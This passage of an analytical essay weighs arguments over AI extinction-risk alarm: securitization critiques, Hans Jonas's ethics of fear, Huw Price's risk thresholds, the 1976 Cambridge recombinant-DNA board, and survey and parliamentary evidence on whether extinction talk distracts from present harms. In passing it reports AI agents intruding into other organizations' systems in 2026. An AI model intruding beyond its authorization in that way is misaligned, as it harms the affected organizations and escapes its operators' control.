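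The examples offered for the catastrophe narrative show that its proponents have access to policymakers, but they do not show that the narrative is locked in. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023. The following year, Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of that bill is evidence against lock-in.

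Bareis and colleagues also count Musk's alliance with President Trump as an example of existential-risk thinking gaining political influence, and believe that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the same agenda to the center of US policy. This is hard to accept, because Andreessen wrote a manifesto against people who want to slow technology down, and Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. These examples suggest that rich technologists have influence in Washington whether or not they are afraid of AI.

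### Critics who take extinction seriously

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study human extinction, made a related complaint a year before ChatGPT appeared. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticized what they called the "techno-utopian approach" that dominated their field. This approach combines the beliefs that humans should use technology to transcend their biological limits, that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, and that the far future matters more than anything happening now.

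On that approach, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without anyone dying, by never reaching its technological potential. Few people would define disaster that way, and Cremer and Kemp objected that a small, unrepresentative group was defining it for everybody. They also objected that stakes this large could justify dangerous remedies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had explored whether constant surveillance of the whole population might be needed to stop someone from building a devastating weapon. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from which futures are worth wanting, and to give the public a part in decisions about both.

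Cremer and Kemp were criticizing a research community, which is different from an alarmed public. Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity probably isn't thinking about colonizing space. Most Americans in recent polls say AI is moving too fast, so a more democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, might well set stricter rules than the experts would. In its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute accepts part of Cremer and Kemp's argument by including a condition of "strong public buy-in," and uses it to support a ban.

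### Restricting access or building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry more about the remedies that fear suggests. They use "normal" to mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. If the danger is that anyone holding a powerful model could cause a catastrophe, the natural response is to make sure few people hold one, through licenses, secrecy and limits on releasing models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the policy for nuclear weapons.

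They object that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and the government bodies that supervise them. They also object that it makes society fragile, because everyone comes to rely on a barrier that may fail as models get cheaper to build. They prefer resilience, which means preparing for misuse where it would do damage. For example, defenders should use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use AI to find them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their orders to guard against engineered viruses.

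*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), co-written by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, proposes that regulators judge whether restrictions are justified by looking at marginal risk, which is the danger an openly available model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine and other existing tools. Alarmed people tend to skip that comparison, since a list of terrible things a model could help with is frightening even if a library could help with all of them.

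Resilience depends on surviving attacks and learning from them, which is impossible after an extinction. It also works only if defenders can keep up, and a hospital with old computers may not patch them as fast as an AI agent can break in. People who think a takeover by AI is likely will therefore see resilience as useful but insufficient. They can add that governments rarely pay for preparedness until voters are worried.

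Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now placing it between the view that superintelligence will remake society and a defense of the status quo. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Their case therefore no longer depends on AI being unimpressive, if it ever did, but it does depend on institutions having time to adapt, which people with short timelines doubt there will be.

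### When officials do not accept the threat

The case depends on officials accepting the threat, and many have declined to. By the theory's standard, a warning that leaders dismiss is a failed move. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025, and called the fear of extinction a hoax in September 2026. Newsom's veto and Sunak's reassurance are further examples.

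Officials who reject the warnings about AI may still give companies and security agencies special treatment because they fear losing to China. Westerstrand and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute's finding that talk of an AI arms race turns the companies' products into "strategic national assets" that deserve state support. Such talk can justify secrecy, subsidies and a larger role for the military even if no one in government believes that AI will escape control. Anyone who blames alarm about AI for a shift in power therefore has to rule out this rivalry as the cause.

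Some threats do justify urgency, as the theory's founders accepted. *Security* allows that a state facing an implacable aggressor may have no choice but to leave normal politics behind. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also say they are not recommending inaction. They cite Elaine Scarry's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2012), which attacks the assumption that in an emergency people can either think or act. People who learn CPR beforehand in a calm classroom, for example, can act quickly without giving up thought. A legislature could similarly decide now who may order the shutdown of a dangerous AI agent, on what evidence, and how soon a court must review the order.

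### Signs that power has moved

To show that alarm has moved power, critics would need to take a particular decision, such as whether a company may release a new model, and find out who could make or block it before and after the alarm. They would have good evidence if a closed committee had taken over the decision from a legislature or an open regulator, the people affected could no longer see the reasons or go to court, and the arrangement had no end date. They would also need to show that officials acted because of the danger from AI. A useful comparison would be a country that feared China just as much but AI less, and did not change its procedures. A new task force under an intelligence chief, such as Trump's "Super Intelligence Force," would count only if it took over decisions rather than just giving advice.

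Before the alarm, the company that built a model usually decided whether to release it. Moving that decision to a secretive government agency would be a poor result for democratic governance, but voters can at least remove the president who appoints the agency's head.

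## The case that public concern is needed to steer the technology

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model. People who defend public concern doubt that any elected body will get a say in these decisions until voters are worried enough to demand it. They also think worry can help people recognize what they would hate to lose and help engineers see what to build differently.

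### Jonas on learning from fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended fear as a guide to technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979. Jonas thought traditional ethics had suited people whose actions affected mainly their neighbors and contemporaries. Modern technology affects people who do not exist yet, and human feelings have not adapted to this. As Ferguson explains in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025), Jonas saw this as a problem of motivation as well as knowledge. A parent fears for a child near a busy road without trying, whereas almost nobody fears for strangers born two centuries from now. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to work out what a technology might do in the long run, picture it, and let it frighten them.

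Jonas chose fear over hope because he believed people recognize an evil far more easily than a good, and disagree about it less. Someone who cannot define privacy may still know at once that they would hate to live with a camera in the bedroom. He called this method of discovery a "heuristics of fear" and advised philosophers who want to know what people "really cherish" to ask what they fear before asking what they wish for. He considered fear only "an extremely useful first word," and accepted that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear.

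The fear Jonas describes is very different from the fright caused by a viral resignation letter, so his argument does not support every kind of alarm. But he does give fear a role at the start of deliberation, which critics who contrast the two tend to overlook. Aristotle similarly observed in the *Rhetoric* that fear makes people deliberate, since nobody deliberates about a hopeless case. Experiments on anxiety can test whether they deliberate well.

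Jonas also held that when forecasts of ruin and of bliss compete, decision-makers should give more weight to the forecast of ruin. He argued that technology takes larger steps than evolution, whose small steps leave room for mistakes. A technology also gains momentum once people depend on it, so they are freest to change course at the beginning. And no improvement could make up for the loss of humanity itself. In his view, people may gamble with their own interests, and sometimes with other people's, but never with "the existence or essence of man as a whole," a line quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. His one exception was that a leader may risk everything to escape total destruction, but not to improve a tolerable life.

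The obvious objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, since almost any invention could conceivably lead to disaster. Refusing an invention can be disastrous too. If AI might cause a catastrophe but might also prevent a pandemic, both building it and refusing it have a bad forecast, and the rule doesn't settle which to choose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which Jonas's work helped to inspire.

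Jonas can reply that the rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, so it does not apply to phonographs or robotaxis. This reply is limited, because "essence" is a flexible word and he wanted people to be open even to "merely conjectural and distant forecasts." He also pointed out that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so it is unfair to mock them when it does not arrive. This is a good answer to lists of failed doomsdays, but it also means that no failed prophecy could count against a prophet.

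Jonas is also an awkward ally for democrats. The same book considers whether a tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices more effectively than a democracy, and some readers have called him an eco-authoritarian for it. Yet Ferguson quotes Jonas's recollection that members of every party invoked him in the Bundestag, the German parliament.

### How low the bar should be

Jonas left open how likely a disaster has to be before it deserves attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024) proposes that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and co-founder of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wants a slogan for this principle as well known as "correlation is not causation."

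His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

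Price also borrows an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas that the burden of proof should fall on whoever risks making the worse mistake. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a threat of extinction would be the worst mistake possible, so people who want to set the threat aside should need very strong evidence.

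Price uses commercial aviation to set a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. By his own principle, the limit for AI should be far lower, because an airliner carries only a few hundred people.

Price wrote the paper in response to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editorial called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they suited technology companies. Price answers that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be so sure when some of the field's leading scientists disagreed. He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks, because decisions about AI now will limit the choices available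 later. This is a fair reply to the editorial's dismissal of extinction risk, but it is less effective against the complaint about attention. An editor could accept a low threshold for discussing extinction risk and still think the subject had met it long ago and was getting too much space.

A purely illustrative calculation shows how low the bar can go. Suppose that a public inquiry into AI costs $100 million and that a government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. The inquiry is then worth its cost if it saves ten lives on average. Suppose also that if AI is on course to kill all 8 billion people, the inquiry has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing it. If *p* is the probability that AI is on that course, the inquiry is worthwhile when

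*p* × 1/1,000 × 8,000,000,000 ≥ 10

or when *p* is at least 1 in 800,000. Someone could think extinction wildly unlikely and still want the inquiry.

But the same arithmetic supports much more than an inquiry. A worldwide ban on advanced AI that cost $10 trillion and had an even chance of preventing extinction would pass the test at a probability of 1 in 4,000. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 4,000 from one of 1 in 4 million for an event that has never happened. The calculation also leaves out the ways a remedy can backfire. A ban might require oppressive surveillance, and an inquiry might persuade a rival government to speed up. If the inquiry were as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it, the 1/1,000 would become zero and no value of *p* could justify the expense.

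Worse, anyone can win this kind of argument by raising the stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but gets his victim's wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Price recognizes the problem and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the problem hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny." His case therefore depends on those estimates, which Bareis and colleagues regard as guesses that look like measurements. Even if the estimates are guesses, they are a good enough reason to hold an inquiry, which is cheap and easy to stop, but a much weaker reason for a worldwide ban.

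### How concern gets an issue onto the agenda

Price's principle identifies what deserves officials' attention, but they have many other demands on it. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a rule can pay people to follow it full time, while a citizen who would bear a small share of the risk has little reason to read the draft. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot to gain organize more easily than large groups whose members each stand to gain little. Defenders of public concern see it as one of the few things that can offset this advantage.

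In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how an issue comes up for decision. He distinguished three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Occasionally the streams meet and briefly open a "policy window", when advocates who have a proposal ready can attach it to the problem of the moment. Public concern can help open the window, but it does not determine which proposal is adopted.

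Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the sudden events that often open such windows. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, actually or potentially harmful, and concentrated on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time, so the industry concerned has little chance to shape the story first. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes tended to produce relief money but much less policy debate, partly because no organized group was pressing for change. An event therefore helps the public most when some organization has prepared for it.

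AI agents' intrusions into other organizations' systems in 2026 fit parts of this definition. But a company that runs an agent may be the first to know what it did and can choose when to tell people. Public Citizen, a consumer group, accuses AI companies of covering up such incidents. In *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, its response to Jacob Coxon's resignation, the group also complains that members of Congress "routinely state their concerns about AI" without passing federal safeguards, and that no agency can investigate a serious AI incident. If that is right, alarm had put AI on the agenda in Washington by September 2026 but had not led Congress to pass safeguards. Companies can also respond to an open window by spending money, including on elections.

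### Worry as advice to designers

Public concern may improve a technology even when no law passes. Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen helped run public dialogues on self-driving vehicles in Britain and came to distrust the thinking behind most such exercises. In *Rejecting acceptance* (2021), they write that the usual model assumes people will learn about a technology, accept it and then adopt it, and that anyone still worried needs more information. They object that this treats people only as users when they are also citizens, and that it presumes the technology already has a settled form.

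Some developers do think this way. In interviews for *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, one spoke of "educating the public," and another wondered whether somebody would have to tell people not to walk out in front of cars.

One of the dialogues involved more than 150 people in five places, from Glasgow to Abergavenny in Wales. Each person attended three workshops in late 2018 and talked with engineers and officials. Some tried a simulator, a highly automated car or a self-driving pod. According to *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019), most participants were positive about the vehicles, but information did not make their worries go away. As they got answers, they went deeper into the subject and raised new questions. Those who rode in the pod at ten miles an hour came away thinking fully automated roads were further off than they had assumed.

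Many of the participants' worries were about things engineers or regulators could change. Participants feared that companies would design for the biggest markets instead of for the people with the greatest needs, such as disabled passengers and people in the countryside. Some wanted to be able to take back control of the car, while others thought the handover itself would be dangerous. Stilgoe reports in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* that participants also wanted the government to make competing developers share information and develop common standards. A company that treated these concerns as a lack of acceptance would have responded with advertising, when design changes such as adding a wheelchair ramp might have done more good.

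The participants had less influence than they wanted. Many believed that self-driving vehicles would come whatever the public thought, but felt they should have a say in how that happened. The organizers had planned to ask what role the government should play, then gave that question a lower priority to make time for one about sharing vehicles. Stilgoe says that nobody should treat such a dialogue as an endorsement or a veto, which leaves a ministry free to ignore it. The participants were also mostly calm, so the dialogue is better evidence for listening to worries than for spreading them.

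### Cambridge, 1976

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, frightened citizens had a veto over recombinant DNA, a technology that joins genetic material from different organisms, often inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and the following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US biomedical research, then wrote guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4.

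At a university meeting, the city councillor Barbara Ackerman heard that Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The day before, she had watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a lethal microbe from space. She told the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years. As Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) recounts, Vellucci warned that anything might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein." This is a clear example of what Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call a technopanic. The scientists' own caution had made the alarm worse. Robert Neer, who later helped the city regulate private laboratories, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' voluntary pause as a sign of guilt.

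The council held two crowded hearings, on June 23 and July 7, 1976. High school students sang at the first, and a banner read "No recombination without representation." Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet," meaning their abbreviations, and demanded a guarantee of zero risk, which nobody could honestly give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist, testified that no such experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism, and Councillor David Clem asked what the hell he would do if one did.

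Clem had realized that he could not judge the biology, but he could judge the process. He objected that the people who stood to gain from the research had also written its rules. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, compared this to letting the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety.

Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years. The council instead voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, and set up a review board to study the danger. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), radical scientists who wanted a national moratorium complained that Harvard had chosen the speakers on both sides of the hearings.

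James Sullivan, the city manager, picked the board's members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the city council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters and opponents because he thought they would only compete to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists because it would be hard to find any who had not already taken sides. Instead he chose residents, including a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner was the first chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, took over as chair.

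The board met twice a week for more than four months. According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), it heard 75 hours of testimony from witnesses who ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. It had the narrow task of deciding whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, but it could hire consultants and request reports from Harvard and MIT. Meanwhile, the council extended the moratorium by three months.

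In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that scientists on both sides were impressed. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement." Matthew Meselson supported it, and his one reservation was that the rules for P3 experiments were strict enough for P4. The board also insisted that the public had to consent to risks taken in the name of knowledge, and that such decisions should not stay within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

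On February 7 Vellucci tried again for a total ban and lost, then joined the other eight councillors in passing the board's proposals. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, and banned more hazardous experiments. Laboratories had to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a new city committee could inspect the laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance also covered privately funded research, which the NIH guidelines did not.

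The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. The NIH relaxed its guidelines, more than a dozen federal bills failed, and Harvard turned the planned laboratory into offices. In 1981 the council extended the rules to private companies, with only Vellucci voting against. Biogen, a genetic engineering firm, opened in the city soon afterward, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits there. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, unexpectedly helped establish the industry in the city. King's explanation is that uncertainty about the rules bothered companies more than the rules themselves.

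### Why it worked, and where it might not

Critics of alarm can also cite Cambridge. The fear was exaggerated and faded, much as ITIF's Tech Panic Cycle predicts. The board did the careful thinking in its meetings, months after the shouting. Victor McElheny, a science reporter who followed the debate, says the council appointed the board only after it had "soaked its head in a bucket of cold water."

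But without the public outcry there would have been no board. Harvard had not consulted the city, and the NIH had produced its guidelines with little public involvement. The moratorium then gave people time to think without committing anyone to a ban. It also did little to delay Harvard, whose new laboratory would not have been ready until May or June of 1977 anyway. The board had a question it could answer and a council ready to act on the answer. Because respected local scientists disagreed in public, board members could compare experts instead of deferring to them.

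Some of this was luck. Park and Thacher warn that the board's independence depended on the attitude of the officials who chose it, so other cities could not count on the same result. They also regret that the board left out larger questions, such as who would profit from genetic engineering and what people might eventually use it for. The narrow question made agreement easier, but it also excluded much of what worried people.

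AI would be harder for a city to handle. Harvard could not easily leave Cambridge, but an AI company can train a model in one state and sell it in all of them. Even in 1977 Ackerman doubted that the city could stop the research and predicted that scientists would move it to "their basements in Belmont," a nearby suburb. Biologists could also test their fears by trying some of the supposedly risky experiments in a high-security laboratory, which gave reassuring results, and they could weaken the bacteria. Nobody has an equally convincing test for whether a future AI agent will stay under control. The council took seven months to get from its first vote to an ordinance, and in that time an AI company may replace the model that caused the concern.

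Robotaxis and data centers are more like the Harvard laboratory because they need streets and land. Where state law lets a city control how its streets and land are used, the city council can still hold a hearing and withhold a permit until it is satisfied with the answers.

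## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as driverless cars that block fire engines and software that rejects qualified job applicants. Researchers can at least partly test this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### The complaint

The June 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticized objected that talk of doomsday spurs countries to race each other to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also objected that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both objections.

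In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list many neglected harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse company laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios." They also dismiss rogue machines as fantasy, a view that became harder to defend after AI agents intruded on other organizations' systems in 2026, but the harms they list are still real.

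In The New York Times' *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind* (2023), the journalist Julia Angwin applied the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms to driverless cars. San Francisco's fire chief had counted 55 times that year when the cars interfered with firefighting, and no federal standard required testing of their software. Angwin wrote that many regulators were "distracted" by far-fetched disasters and that the AI bills in Congress were "largely focused on doomer concerns."

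Angwin's essay also contains a simpler explanation for the missing tests. The federal government regulates a car's hardware and the states license its driver, so neither was clearly responsible for testing software that drives. Because that division is far older than the pause letter, alarm about extinction cannot have created the gap, though it may have kept officials from closing it. Members of Congress also addressed present harms in 2023, introducing bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights.

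Some people who warn of extinction rank it above everything else. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter." Others deny that anyone has to choose between preventing extinction and addressing present harms. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent the extreme ones.

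*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four researchers in Noema, gives the most explicit account of how distraction might work. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same issue. This is sensible, but it doesn't show which topics lose attention as a result. A newspaper that adds a story about rogue AI might drop one about biased AI or one about an unrelated subject such as football.

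### Testing readers

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts individual readers from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a service that recruits survey participants. The first, on February 1, had 3,000 American participants, the second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient hypothesis after seeing the results.

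Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated what Hoes and Gilardi call capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up a harm's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately about the harm's likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. Study 3 used all three measures.

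The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted *P* value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since a researcher who tests dozens will find some apparent effects by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | *P* | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
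| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
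| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on ratings of immediate risks are also positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that these ratings would fall. The only one of the seven that clearly holds after the adjustment is the rise of 0.18 in Study 1.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The adjusted *P* value of 0.051 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but the difference is too small to justify ignoring the result. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because it found a small rise. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in Study 2.

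But Study 3 was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. If the extinction headlines had distracted only British readers, Study 3 could not have detected it. Even in Study 2, the same headlines seem to have made immediate harms look more likely, though that evidence is weak. It is hard to say whether someone who thinks a harm is more likely but less serious has been distracted from it.

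### What the experiments leave out

Participants read five headlines once and then answered questions. Someone who has read about extinction every week since 2023 may respond differently, perhaps by tuning out or losing interest in everything else. The control group had also lived through a year of such coverage before the first experiment began. If that coverage had already distracted people from present harms, it would have affected both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. The experiments therefore measure the effect of slightly more alarm on people who had already been exposed to a lot of it.

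Participants can also give every danger a nine, because ratings don't make them choose between dangers the way an editor must choose between stories for the front page. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the dangers, which forces a choice, but the main results come from the ratings.

Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that their results show no direct effect on public concern about immediate risks. But Angwin's complaint was about officials, and Price and Connelly noted in *Nature and the Machines* in the summer of 2023 that existential risk was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

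### Shares and totals

People who argue about institutional attention often mean different things by it, either the share of a legislature's time on AI that goes to present harms or the total time those harms receive. Talk of extinction probably lowers the share, because it adds a subject, but it may also increase the time spent on AI overall. Suppose a committee used to spend ten days a year on AI, eight of them on present harms, and after an alarm it spends twenty days, ten of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but present harms get two more days. Alarm reduces the time spent on present harms only if their share falls by a larger factor than the total time spent on AI grows.

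Parliaments have been talking about AI more. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that touched on AI or automation rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, an increase of 60 percent. A present harm such as discrimination would therefore have come up in a smaller share of all speeches only if its share of AI speeches had fallen by more than about 38 percent.

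By contrast, the share of AI speeches that concerned jobs, skills or conditions at work rose from 18.0 percent in 2023 to 33.8 percent by early 2026. These speeches roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from 0.19 to 0.57 percent, while other AI speeches also became more common.

This fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so their data can't show whether the parliaments that talked about it most neglected the subject of work. Much of the talk about work was also optimistic, and speeches about AI and productivity don't count as attention to harm. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were to promote and invest in AI, 21.8 percent to regulate or restrict it, and 2.3 percent to compensate workers.

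### Newspapers and committee rooms

The evidence on newspapers is thinner. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the risks that appear in news articles with those in academic papers. Journalists gave more weight than academics did to tangible effects on society, such as economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation. Misuse ranked second in the news and third in the papers, although that category can cover anything from a scam to a bioweapon. The comparison makes it hard to argue that extinction dominates news coverage of AI, but it cannot show whether present harms would have received more coverage if extinction had not been discussed.

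US state legislatures also seem to have focused on present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the reports of state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of the reports and 46 percent of the relevant papers, and excessive reliance on AI in 27 and 32 percent. The clearest difference was in severe but unlikely dangers, to which the committees paid significantly less attention than the researchers did. These figures count a passing mention the same as a chapter, so they measure attention only roughly, but they are some evidence against Angwin's complaint.

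*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at the height of the first alarm. Leach agrees with the critics that senators neglected present harms, including discrimination and environmental damage, but blames three ideas other than extinction. Industry witnesses told senators that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that it should follow American values, and many senators came to agree. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

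If Leach is right, the promise of a cure for cancer can distract senators from present harms as effectively as the threat of extinction can. But Leach was looking for ideas about progress that suit the industry, and someone looking for talk of doomsday in the same 15 hours of testimony might have found more of it. The subjects of the hearings are easier to interpret. One of the six hearings was entirely about journalism and another was about election deepfakes, so at least a third of them dealt with present harms.

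In Europe, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 AI policy experts in mid-2024, including officials from the European Commission and Parliament. Several volunteered that near-term risks worried them more than existential ones. When asked about threats to democratic societies, 55 percent of those in the first round chose concentrated power, 46 percent disinformation and 41 percent algorithmic discrimination. The researchers had invited 203 people, and those who replied may not be typical.

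Britain provides better evidence for the critics. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected to catastrophe, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organizers said that existing international processes and each country's own laws were better suited to addressing present harms. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar defense, pointing out that climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to other meetings. But the British government had disbanded its advisory board on AI ethics two months before the summit, which makes this defense less reassuring. Even so, the critics would need to show that British regulators then did less about present harms, and the board's closure is only weak evidence of that.

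### Researchers and funders

Researchers' attention is easier to measure because they publish papers. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, papers on AI safety, which they define as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of each year's papers. Papers on AI ethics, which includes topics such as discrimination and privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213, or from about 5 to 6 percent.

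So safety research overtook ethics research without shrinking it. But critics can point out that ethics had fallen to 4.2 percent of papers by 2025 at the machine learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish. Ethics research might also have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students and so much money.

Little of the new safety research is about extinction or other catastrophes, even if talk of catastrophe drew researchers into the field. Silva and Oduro classify 72 percent of it as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons.

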